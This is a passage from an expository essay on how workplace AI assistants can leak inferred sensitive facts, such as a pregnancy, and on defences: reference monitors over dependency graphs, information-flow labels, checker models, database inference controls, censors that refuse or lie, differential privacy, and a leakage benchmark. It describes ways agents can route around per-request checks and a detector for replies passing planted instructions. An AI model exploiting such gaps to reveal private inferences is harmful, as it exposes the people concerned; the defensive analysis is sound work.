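Access control keeps the memo closed in this example but may not keep its contents secret. If the accounts show an unexplained reserve of £4 million and the annexes include a contract with lawyers who specialise in polluted land, the third agent could infer roughly what the memo contains. A warning that one source is missing might even encourage the analyst to make the same guess.

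### Rules on combining sources

The simplest check takes the list of sources behind an answer and the recipient's name, and allows or refuses the combination. One of Tallam's seven requirements for any adequate system is that administrators can state which combinations are permitted for a given person, and that the system enforces this before it returns a result. Some tools can already do part of this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

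Joan's employer could rule that no answer to a line manager may draw on both an employee's calendar and her expense claims. This would have blocked the answer in October. But the assistant could try again with only the calendar and the leave requests, and on the invented figures for Joan, even a single source exceeds the 10% threshold. A ban on combinations also wouldn't block an answer based only on a calendar entry that reads "Ultrasound".

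The ban must name the recipient, because the accounts department has good reason to compare a taxi claim with the calendar. It must also apply across requests. Otherwise the assistant could read the calendar on Monday, save a summary, and combine it with the expense claims on Tuesday.

### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Closing that gap requires provenance, a record of which sources contributed to an output. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from the record of who delegated authority to whom, because an agent can have valid authority for an action but base it on information it should not have used.

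Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built a system called PCAS that keeps such a record and enforces rules on it. Each message, tool call and tool result becomes a point in a graph, with arrows from the earlier events it depended on. When an agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, a program called a reference monitor intercepts it. The monitor collects everything the action depends on, directly or through any number of steps, which Palumbo and colleagues call the backward slice. It then tests the slice against rules in a logic language derived from Datalog. Two lines of Datalog are enough to define dependence:

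1. *B* depends on *A* if an arrow runs from *A* to *B*.
2. *B* also depends on *A* if an arrow runs from *A* to something that *B* depends on.

If a rule forbids the action, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else. The model cannot get past the monitor by arguing, because an ordinary program applies the rules.

With this graph, the company could apply its ban to Tuesday's answer, because that answer depends on Monday's summary, which depends on the calendar. The graph would also show where stored guesses came from. The note "Joan: pregnant, due April" would lead back to appointments and receipts rather than to anything Joan had said, so the next program to read it could identify it as an inference. If the note turned out to be wrong, the company could find every later answer that depended on it.

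PCAS is best known for raising compliance with policies from 48% to 93%, a figure that Tallam cites in discussing how to control combined results, but it is weak evidence for that purpose. Palumbo and colleagues used six customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, each selected to provoke a particular kind of violation. Three models attempted each task five times with PCAS and five times with only written instructions, passing 84 of 90 attempts with PCAS and 43 of 90 without it. The six remaining failures were mistakes in reasoning, such as leaving a passenger off a booking, not violations. The rules covered matters like which reasons justify a cancellation and which card should receive a refund. The test therefore supports the claim that a monitor can enforce a clearly stated rule on actions, which added about 20% to running time, but it does not test whether a monitor can recognise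 a conclusion.

A more basic weakness of the graph as a detector of inferences is that it records only what could have influenced an answer. When a language model writes a reply, the system draws an arrow to it from every message in the model's input, whether or not the model used that message. If Joan's taxi receipts are anywhere in the conversation, the graph shows every later reply as depending on them, even one about the canteen. Zhou and Zhang add that such checks work only for events the monitor observes. If a manager copies an answer into a separate chatbot, the monitor can't trace how it is used there.

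### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to the data themselves. What goes in is data with labels, and what comes out is a label on every output. The system gives each output the combined restrictions of everything that went into it. In the version described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), data may leave the system only if all recipients have permission to read them. Suppose Joan's records have these labels:

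| Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Joan, her manager |
| Expense claims | Joan, the accounts department |
| Leave requests | Joan, her manager, the personnel department |
| Any answer based on all three | Joan |

The October answer could go only to Joan, so the system would withhold it from her manager. But this works only because the manager may not read expense claims. In many companies managers approve those claims, so the manager would be allowed to read all three sources and the system would release the answer. Labels of this kind extend access control from inputs to outputs. To withhold a conclusion drawn from sources the recipient may read, the company has to add a special label, such as one that bars managers from anything derived from an expense claim.

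*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. Of the mechanisms compared in the survey, it is the only one that covers both leaks from combining sources and leaks that build up across sessions, because its labels stay on a fact when an agent combines it with others or saves it to memory.

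The same persistence makes labels spread. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet calculate which inputs a language model's output reflects, so a cautious system must assume it reflects all of them. Soon almost everything has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Suppose an assistant makes 20 tool calls in a conversation, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 20, returns sensitive data. That call and all later ones get the label, which is 52.5% of the calls on average. With four sensitive calls at random points, the average is 84%.

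Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this label creep and studied whether better system design could prevent it. They simulated agents passing data to one another, without running any language model, and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Most of their experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each. The label spread less when agents could communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Confining the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread too. Joan's employer, for example,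 could have a separate agent handle only expense claims. No design stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label.

Two other remedies are possible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes hiding data from the model that plans the work. The planner handles a sealed variable called something like "Joan's calendar" and passes it to a tool without reading it. This works for booking meetings, but for the March project some model has to read the calendar and judge what it means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Graded labels would fit the problem much better, since a manager can learn almost nothing about a pregnancy from one mention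 of a free Tuesday. But someone would still have to produce the estimates for a language model's outputs.

### Reading the finished output

To remove a label safely, a system has to check what the output contains. The simplest check is to search for words such as "pregnant" or "maternity", but this misses "Joan may be away from March". Measuring how much the output overlaps with its sources is hardly better. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested such a classifier on a related task, detecting replies that pass a planted instruction from one agent to the next. When one model wrote the replies, the classifier missed 8 of the 19 that passed on the instruction and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, mostly ones that quoted or reused text on request. Overlap should be even worse for detecting inferences, because "Joan is probably pregnant" shares almost no words with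 a taxi receipt that might have led to it.

A language model can compare meanings instead of words. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way in FlowSeal, a defence for personal assistants. An ordinary program intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When it needs a judgement about content, it calls a separate model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed output. This model does not read the conversation, so an outsider has no chance to manipulate it. In tests with eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal kept leaks of protected items to between 0% and 3.3%, and the assistant scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. These are good results for recorded facts, such as a diagnosis, but there is no record of Joan's pregnancy for the checker to compare with. It would have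 to infer the pregnancy from her receipts and appointments.

In a later version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues describe a case much like Joan's. They divided a personal assistant into separate agents for the user's different relationships. The agent that serves the manager of the user, Alex, asks Alex's private agent whether he or she is free for a meeting this week. The private agent finds notes about a doctor's appointment, new medication and a failed pitch to a client, and its first draft mentions the doctor and the stress. A checking model is asked whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absences and finds that it does, so the monitor blocks it. The private agent then writes a new version using only the rejected draft, so it can remove details but has no new ones to add, and the manager learns only which days are free.

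This was a demonstration, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model can miss a cleverly worded reason. The bigger problem for Joan is that the check looks for stated reasons. "Joan is unavailable on Thursday morning, and again four weeks later" contains no reason, but it gives the manager some of the same evidence the assistant used.

To catch this, the company could have a second model play the manager. The model would receive the draft answer, the restricted conclusion and whatever the company knows about the manager's background knowledge. It would estimate the chance that Joan is pregnant before and after reading the draft, and the system would flag the draft if the second estimate exceeded the threshold. The method seems feasible, since language models are already good at guessing personal facts from text. It also tests what a reader could work out, which is what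 the company cares about.

The check's weakness is that it depends on what the manager knows. The label "avoid for long projects" left the chance that Joan is pregnant at 9%, just under the threshold. If the manager also remembers that Joan refused wine, and pregnant employees are three times as likely as others to do so, the chance rises to 23%. A checker without the information about the wine would still approve the label.

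Hints from several answers can also combine. If each of three independent hints triples the odds, one hint puts the chance at about 8%, and all three raise it to 46%. So the checker needs to read the earlier answers to the same manager along with the new draft.

### The March question under each check

Suppose the assistant has read all three sources to answer the question about the March project, and the manager is not allowed to read expense claims. The first three columns show possible answers. The last column shows a reply to an innocent question later in the same conversation, for which the assistant looks only at the calendar.

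| Check | "Joan is probably pregnant" | "Joan may be away from March" | "Choose Priya", with no reason | "Joan is free on Tuesday at three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on combining calendar and claims, one request at a time | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| The same ban, applied through a dependency graph | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Labels, with no declassification | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
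| Search for forbidden words | Blocks | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Second model playing the manager | Blocks | Probably blocks | Probably passes | Passes |

The checks on sources would block "Choose Priya" even if Priya were the best candidate, because they detect that the assistant had evidence for a forbidden conclusion, whether or not it drew that conclusion. The checks on text would allow the same words even if the assistant chose Priya only because of the suspected pregnancy.

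The two kinds of check work better together. The company could use the dependency graph to find answers to managers that draw on calendars or claims, and have the second model read only those. This would catch most statements and hints without blocking the reply about Tuesday. It would still miss a decision against Joan that doesn't reveal the sensitive conclusion behind it, so the company would have to either block rankings that may not rest on such a conclusion or accept some that do.

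### What a checker has to be shown

Some mistakes are unavoidable however good the checking model is. Suppose the personnel file lists 10 March as the start of Joan's maternity leave, and the assistant drafts a message telling her manager the date. The message is harmless if Joan has already told the manager in person, but if she has told only the personnel department, it reveals something she wanted to keep back. The checking model can't distinguish the two cases because the request, the records and the draft are the same in both.

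Xiao proves that a checker which receives only these texts cannot do better than chance on such a pair. A checker that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong in one of the two cases. If it instead allows the message at random, with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second. Its average accuracy is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½

Xiao illustrates the proof with 64 pairs of requests for contact details. The texts in each pair are identical, but a separate policy allows the reply in one case and forbids it in the other. A checker without the policy got 64 of 128 cases right, and one that consulted the policy got all 128. These results follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they do not measure how well any real checker works.

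The result applies to evenly matched pairs, and a checker may look much better in practice. If 95 of 100 employees in Joan's position had already told their managers, a checker that allowed every message would be right 95% of the time. But its five errors would affect the only people the rule protects. A company that tests its checker should therefore include matched pairs and not rely on overall accuracy.

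The checker must receive every fact the policy's decision depends on. Under the example rule, with the exemption narrowed as suggested earlier, these are the recipient, the purpose, and whether Joan has told that recipient. Storing the last fact is awkward because an entry such as "Joan: has told personnel but not her manager" would itself reveal the pregnancy. The company can avoid this by recording only permissions. Until Joan allows her manager to know, the checker finds no entry for her, as for a colleague who isn't pregnant, and treats the missing entry as a refusal.

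The checker also has to get these facts from a source that the recipient cannot influence. If it took them from the conversation, the manager could write that Joan had already shared her news. FlowSeal's checker avoids that risk by not reading the conversation, but it would also miss a genuine announcement there. Joan would have to record her permission somewhere the manager cannot edit, and the program that intercepts the message would have to look it up.

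## What refusing to answer can and cannot hide

Even if a checker stops every forbidden statement, Joan's manager may still learn that she is pregnant by combining several permitted answers or noticing which questions the assistant refuses. Database researchers have studied both problems since the 1970s, mostly with payrolls, census tables and medical files in mind. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* lists inference controls as a separate safeguard from access controls. Inference controls stop people from using a carefully designed series of statistical questions to deduce confidential facts.

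### Finding one salary by subtraction

A statistical database gives totals and averages for groups but not individual records. Suppose a department employs five men and one woman. All six salaries total £420,000 and the men's total £340,000, so the woman earns £80,000, even though the database never gave a figure for fewer than five people. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, says that harmless-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them.

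*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small and very large groups almost always fails to hide individuals' figures. Large groups must be refused because subtracting the total for everyone but Joan from the total for everyone gives Joan's figure. In the paper's example, a college has 12 employees, and its database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, so the database refuses to give a salary total for female computer science professors. But it does report that the five women earn $90,000 together, and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 together. Dodd therefore earns $15,000.

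A tracker is a description, such as "women who are not computer science professors", that lets someone calculate a forbidden answer from permitted ones. This one works only for Dodd, and only for someone who already knows her sex and job. A general tracker works for every person in the database and requires no such knowledge. It is just a group of medium size, which someone uses as padding. If *C* is the forbidden group, *T* the tracker and *q* the total for a group, then

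*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone)

With the college's seven men as *T*, the totals give 119 + 90 − 194 = 15 thousand dollars, which is Dodd's salary again. Including the men makes the group large enough to ask about, and their salaries then cancel out of the sum.

If the smallest permitted group has *k* members and the database has *n* people, any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members is a general tracker. In a company of 1,000 with a minimum of 10, any group of 20 to 980 people qualifies. Raising the minimum adds little protection. Denning and colleagues extend the method to minimums as high as a third of the database, which already rule out about two-thirds of all group sizes. They conclude that severe limits on group size can make a database useless for statistics without securing its records.

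Rules that check each question separately fail because every question in such an attack obeys them, and only the combined answers expose anyone. *Secure Databases* (1979) found the same weakness in the access controls of its day. Even those that tracked where information came from kept no record of the answers a user had already received.

Joan's manager could learn about her by subtraction without meaning any harm. The manager might ask how many of the team will probably be away in spring, and later ask the same about the team without Joan. If the answers are two and one, the manager can infer that Joan will probably be away, even though neither answer mentions her. To prevent this, the system has to compare each new question with earlier answers, which database researchers call auditing. It must also account for two managers who ask one question each and then compare answers.

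An auditor can decide whether to answer a question about exact totals without seeing the salaries. Subtracting the total for the five men from the total for all six people gives the woman's salary, whatever it is, so the auditor can refuse the question about the men based only on who is in each group. With other kinds of question, the decision may depend on the data, and then a refusal reveals something about the data.

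### When the refusal is the answer

Suppose three employees received bonuses of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the database has already reported that the largest is 5. A user then asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If the true answer is 5, the database can give it, because the user can't tell which of the two is 5 and so learns no one's exact bonus. If the answer is 4, giving it would reveal that *c* is 5, so the database refuses. But a user who knows that the database refuses only when the answer would expose *c* can infer from the refusal that *c* is 5.

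*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) remedies this by having the auditor decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. The auditor considers only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, and checks whether any answer that is still possible would expose someone. In the bonus example, 4 is a possible answer and would expose *c*, so the auditor refuses whatever the bonuses are. The auditing is called simulatable because users could run the same check themselves. They could therefore predict the refusal, so they learn nothing new from it.

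This approach leaves more questions unanswered. If each of the three employees is equally likely to have the largest bonus, only a third of the possible cases need a refusal, but the auditor refuses in all of them. Later researchers have tried to extend the idea to more kinds of question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), for example, proposes a method for a mixture of totals, maximums, minimums and deviations.

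An assistant can leak in the same way. Suppose the manager asks about each member of the team, and the assistant says that it has seen no sign of a pregnancy for Priya but that it cannot discuss the matter for Joan. To work out how much the manager learns, assume that 3% of employees are pregnant, as before. Assume also that the assistant suspects a pregnancy in 80% of those who are pregnant and 2% of those who are not, and that it always refuses to answer when it suspects one.

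| Other employees for whom the assistant also refuses | Chance of a pregnancy after a refusal | Share of all employees for whom it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 4% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 11% | 23% |
| 50%, chosen at random | 5% | 52% |
| All | 3% | 100% |

Refusing at random for a fifth of the other employees isn't quite enough to meet the 10% threshold in the example rule. The random choices would also have to be permanent. If the assistant made a new random choice each time, the manager could ask about Joan ten times, and ten refusals in a row would point to a real suspicion.

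Under the simulatable policy in the last row, the assistant refuses, before reading any records, to say whether any named employee is pregnant, unless that employee has allowed the manager to know. The company loses little, because managers rarely have a good reason to ask. The refusals must also match in wording and timing, because a pause while the assistant reads the calendar, or a delay while a person reviews only the suspicious cases, would give the manager the same clue.

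The question about the March project is harder, since an assistant that refused every staffing question would be useless. The nearest equivalent to refusing them all is to decide in advance which kinds of records may affect the answer, and to use the same kinds for every employee. If the assistant used only booked leave, its answer would reveal nothing from Joan's taxi receipts, but it would wrongly treat her as free in March.

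### A list of sentences the user must not learn

*Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets* (Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, 1983) studied refusals in databases that answer questions about individual facts. Later researchers developed this into controlled query evaluation, in which the policy is a list of sentences that a user must not come to know, such as "Joan is pregnant". Before each answer, a program called a censor checks whether the new answer, combined with all the earlier answers and everything the user is assumed to have known at the start, logically implies a sentence on the list. If it does, the censor changes the new answer.

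*Refusal in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2004) gives an exact test of whether a censor is safe. For every listed sentence that is true, there must be another possible database where the sentence is not true but the user would have received exactly the same answers. The user then cannot tell which of the two databases is the real one, however many questions they ask.

One example is a database of job applicants that includes their illnesses. An employer must not learn that an applicant has cancer, but may learn that an applicant does not. If the database answered "no" for every applicant without cancer and refused for the rest, each refusal would reveal that the applicant has cancer. So the censor refuses whenever a yes or a no would imply a listed sentence. Applicants without cancer lose an answer that would have helped them, which is the same drawback as in simulatable auditing.

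This censor is safe even if users know the list and understand how the censor works. Sicherman and colleagues also considered users who don't know what is secret. A censor can safely answer more of their questions. An employer could hardly rely on such ignorance, because staff would soon notice which subjects the assistant avoids.

Even "I don't know" can reveal a secret. In *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2007), Biskup and Weibert describe Jim, who secretly goes to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework. He must hide both the result and the fact that he knows it from his wife. Their policies therefore specify which of "true", "false" and "unknown" a user may not infer about each sentence. A company would need such a policy if its planning system left the "available in spring" field blank only for employees with unannounced leave.

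### Refusing, lying and mixing the two

A censor can also lie, but then it must hide the fact that at least one sentence on its list is true, as well as hiding each sentence. Suppose the list contains "Joan is pregnant" and "Joan has cancer", and the manager knows that the clinic near her taxi stop treats only pregnant women and cancer patients. The manager asks whether Joan attends it. A truthful "yes" implies neither sentence on its own, so a censor that checks only the individual sentences would allow it. The manager then asks whether she is pregnant, and the censor lies and says "no". The manager concludes that Joan has cancer, and the censor cannot deny that without contradicting its earlier answers. It could have avoided this by lying about the clinic.

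*Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) explains that a system that only lies must protect every "either this or that" combination of secrets, and a system that only refuses must withhold some harmless answers. The paper's mixed method avoids both problems. The censor tells the truth if that is safe, lies if only the lie is safe, and refuses only if both would imply a listed sentence. In Joan's case, the three methods would respond as follows.

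| Method | "Does Joan attend the clinic?" | Then, "Is she pregnant?" | "Is she pregnant?", asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Lying | No (a lie) | No (a lie) | No (a lie) |
| Mixing | Yes | Refuses | No (a lie) |

All three methods depend on a correct list of what the user already knows. If the manager knows something the company left out, a censor that refuses may reveal a secret, but everything it has said remains true. If the assistant lies instead, a manager who has seen Joan at the clinic will catch the lie, and two managers who compare answers may find that it has told them different things. What users know about the policy matters too. For databases with gaps, *A framework for inference control in incomplete logic databases* (2008) reports that its straightforward approach produced no suitable mixed method for users who do not know what is secret.

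The censor also has to work out everything that follows from what the user knows. *Controlled Query Evaluation with Open Queries for a Decidable Relational Submodel* (2006) points out that earlier foundational work assumed this was possible, however complex the logic, and covered only yes-or-no questions. It removes both limits for a restricted class of databases. *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) extends the policies, which had mostly been lists of fixed sentences. A workplace assistant is still far from what these systems can handle, because it answers in ordinary prose and nobody has written general knowledge about pregnancy as a set of logical sentences.

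For Joan, a more serious weakness is that the censor protects only against certainty. The assistant could report every appointment and taxi fare without breaking the rule, even if they left her manager 97% sure that she is pregnant, because the manager would still not be certain. Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise security models that prevent only the exact reconstruction of sensitive data, and propose a stricter goal called full deniability, in which answers reveal nothing about the sensitive data. Their algorithm hides as little of the remaining data as it can. But full deniability would require the assistant to hide any appointment that is more common among pregnant employees, and it needs those appointments to book meetings.

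### Why lying is unacceptable for most assistants

Lying has an advantage over refusing, because users notice a refusal at once but may never notice a lie. A lie might be justified if a violent former partner were asking where someone lives. For an ordinary assistant, however, the case against lying is strong. Biskup and Weibert note that a system that refuses but never lies gives reliable answers, which matters in a hospital where doctors and nurses use them to choose medication. It also matters in Joan's office, where a manager who believes a false "no" might put her on the rota for work with solvents.

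Lying is also less useful than the formal theory makes it seem. A safe censor has to work even when users understand its method. Such users know the assistant would say "no" whether or not Joan was pregnant, so they learn exactly as much from that answer as from a refusal. A lie hides more than a refusal only from people who don't know the method, and it does so by deceiving them.

The manager would also discover the lie when Joan announced her pregnancy, and would then have reason to doubt what the assistant said about expense claims too. AI developers generally train assistants not to deceive their users, and an employer that wanted an exception for pregnancies would have to trust the model to lie only about those. A fixed reply such as "I don't answer questions about colleagues' health" is true, and it protects Joan just as well if the assistant gives it for every colleague.

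### Why no useful answer is safe against all background knowledge

An honest system can also give answers that it labels as inexact. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both keep its records completely secret and give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. Dorothy Denning then proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the group, so that the user can't control whose records the sample includes. The error is small for large groups but grows as groups get smaller, which makes it much harder to work out one person's data by subtracting one answer from another.

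Making answers inexact cannot prevent every inference about a person if the answers are still useful. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, 2010) proves that no useful release of information can meet this standard against every kind of background knowledge. In the paper's example, a person's exact height is a secret, and someone knows that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Gross's height, even if it contains no data about her.

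The general proof uses the released information as a key. A useful release gives the user information they could not have predicted, and that information can decode a secret that someone has encoded to match it. Suppose a colleague knows that Joan is pregnant and that an odd number of staff were absent last Thursday. The colleague tells the manager, "Joan is pregnant if the number was odd, and not if it was even." Had the number been even, the colleague would have said the reverse. As long as odd and even are equally likely, the remark leaves the manager's estimate at 3%. The attendance figure alone reveals nothing about Joan either. But anyone who has both the remark and the figure knows that she is pregnant. The same method works for a longer secret, but it needs more unpredictable information.

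The proof rules out a guarantee that covers all background knowledge. It does not show that ordinary answers leak much, because nobody gives hints like this in practice. The company can only choose which knowledge to guard against, such as the refused wine, or promise something narrower than secrecy.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the best-known narrower promise. Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It limits how much the output can depend on any one person's data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set *S* of possible outputs,

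P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. At ε = 0.1, changing Joan's record can make any output at most about 11% more likely. Suppose the manager knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 3% chance that Joan's record shows a pregnancy. One answer could raise that estimate to at most 3.3%, or at most 7.8% if ε = 1.

A database usually keeps the promise by adding random noise to its answers. For a count, the noise must average about 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the answer is off by about 10 people on average. That error is tolerable in a report on 10,000 employees but too large to be useful for a team of six. The noise makes subtraction unreliable. The promise also covers repeated questions, because the values of ε add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each total at most 1, and the database has to stop answering once the total reaches a set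 limit.

The March question depends on the details of individual records, which differential privacy suppresses. Suppose the assistant would have a 50% chance of recommending Joan if her calendar were empty. At ε = 0.1, that chance would have to be at least 45% whatever her calendar contained, even if she had booked the whole spring off. A company could sensibly use differential privacy for annual absence figures, but not for choosing a project leader.

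The promise also does not cover conclusions about a person drawn from other people's data. In a standard example of Dwork's, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premium. The smoker is worse off, but the study would have reached the same result without that smoker's data, so the promise holds. Similarly, a differentially private study of other companies might find that 27% of employees with Joan's pattern of Thursday appointments are pregnant. A manager who can see her calendar could apply that figure to her, although she was never in the study.

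This gap is deliberate, because a standard that treated such conclusions as breaches would forbid researchers from learning anything general about people, including that smoking causes cancer. In effect, differential privacy treats Joan's case the way Mainz treats the inference from Jones's pickup truck to his politics.

A developer can train a language model with differential privacy, which limits what the model retains about any one person in its training data. But the model would still learn how often pregnant women have check-ups, because so many texts mention it. The guarantee also covers only the training data, so it doesn't protect Joan's calendar and taxi receipts, which the assistant reads later, when the manager asks about March.

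## How well AI models keep to rules on inference

The checks and censors described so far work from outside the language model. Joan's employer could also, at almost no cost, write its rule into the assistant's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Whether that works depends on how the developer has trained the model to treat personal information, and whether the model leaves out clues as reliably as stated facts.

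### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. It published the current version on 29 October 2026, together with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rules have five levels of authority, according to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Nothing in a conversation can override a rule at the top level, called root, but context can override a guideline at the bottom level if it makes clear that the user wants something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information as a harm that root rules exist to prevent.

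A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes one of its main rules, that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model has to weigh the benefit of using a fact against the risk that it is outdated, misread or seen by the wrong people. It should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. Under that last rule, an assistant that inferred the note "Joan: pregnant, due April" should mark it as a guess.

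The Spec also adopts contextual integrity by name. In its example, a woman who told the model about her pregnancy in an earlier conversation later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. This is close to Joan's case, but the woman stated the fact herself, so the example settles who may be told about a pregnancy but not whether a model may infer one from taxi receipts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. In a harder version of this one, a colleague would ask whether she can fly to a trade fair in February, and the true and useful reply, "I can't fly that month", would hint at the pregnancy.

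Much of the guidance on memory concerns the user's own information, and Joan is not the user of her company's assistant. The Spec does extend to people like her through care, one of the five values OpenAI lists behind the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. But another rule could work against her. KIberblick reports that a model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context, which is sensible when the memories belong to the person asking. If Joan's manager asks why the assistant passed her over, a full answer would disclose the pregnancy, and the company would have to decide which duty comes first.

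In the October 2025 version, a root-level rule headed "Protect people's privacy" forbade OpenAI's models to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online (OpenAI, 2025). A model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. The rule applied only when somebody asked for such information, and Joan's manager asked only about a project. Another rule let models translate, summarise or classify sensitive material that the user had supplied, provided the output contained only material from that input. On a strict reading, a model could sort Joan's receipts by date for her manager but could not add that she is probably pregnant.

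OpenAI's privacy policy also has a clause on inference, though it binds the company and not the model. OpenAI promises not to "process sensitive Personal Data for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer" in a March 2026 version recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The wording resembles California's provision on sensitive information. The clause limits only inferences from sensitive data, so it doesn't address Joan's problem, which is a sensitive conclusion drawn from ordinary data.

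Mowshowitz describes the Claude Constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec, as emphasising character and virtue more than rules of action. An auditor can test a rule about what a draft to colleagues may contain much more easily than a virtue such as discretion. But a model with good judgement might handle clues that no rule mentions.

All these documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so finding out how they behave requires an experiment.

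### InferPriv

Privacy benchmarks for AI assistants have mostly checked whether a model discloses a fact outright. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* describes one, CIMemories, that gives a model synthetic profiles with over 100 attributes per person and tests whether it shares the appropriate ones. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Joan's problem by measuring how often an assistant's message lets the recipient work out a sensitive fact, even if the message never mentions it.

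They invented 10 people and gave each one 27 memories of the kind an assistant might accumulate, such as a job, hobbies, purchases, a dietary preference and a meeting that could not move. To these they added three records pointing to one of 10 sensitive attributes:

- type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome or gout;
- Judaism or Islam;
- financial distress or a low income.

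One diabetes record, for example, was a tax document that itemised insulin. The model then had to answer one of 10 routine messages on the person's behalf, most of them about hotels, travel or meals. Ten people, 10 attributes and 10 messages make 1,000 combinations. Removing implausible ones, such as a pregnant man, left 950.

Some sensitive facts belong in a reply. To avoid counting these as leakage, Huang and colleagues had three language models pick out every explicit constraint in the memories and judge whether the reply to each message had to respect it. The three models agreed on 94.5% of the 660 judgements, and the researchers settled the other 36 by hand. In 98 of the 100 pairings of an attribute with a message, the reply needed nothing from the sensitive records, and only these pairings counted towards leakage.

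Each model under test wrote five replies per case. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, played a curious recipient. It saw the reply alone, without the memories or a list of possible answers, and made up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. A recipient can also guess right by luck, or because something in the ordinary memories happens to suggest the attribute. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated every case without the three sensitive records and subtracted the result. Their measure of inferential leakage, for *k* guesses, is

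leakage = average of [ max *I*(*y*) − max *I*(*y*₀) ]

Here *y* is a reply written with the sensitive records and *y*₀ is a reply written without them. *I* is 1 if one of the recipient's first *k* guesses names the attribute and 0 otherwise. Each maximum is over five replies, so one revealing reply is enough to make it 1. If the recipient named the attribute in 40 of 100 cases with the records and in 4 of 100 without them, leakage would be 36%.

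Direct disclosure was simpler to measure. A reply counted if it contained a word from a short list for the attribute, such as "diabetic".

Huang and colleagues tested five models with two sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions asked for a reply that used the memories to accommodate the person's needs. The privacy version also told the assistant not to overshare sensitive personal information and to include only the details the recipient needed. The figures on inference are for three guesses.

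| Model | Direct, ordinary | Inferential, ordinary | Direct, privacy | Inferential, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
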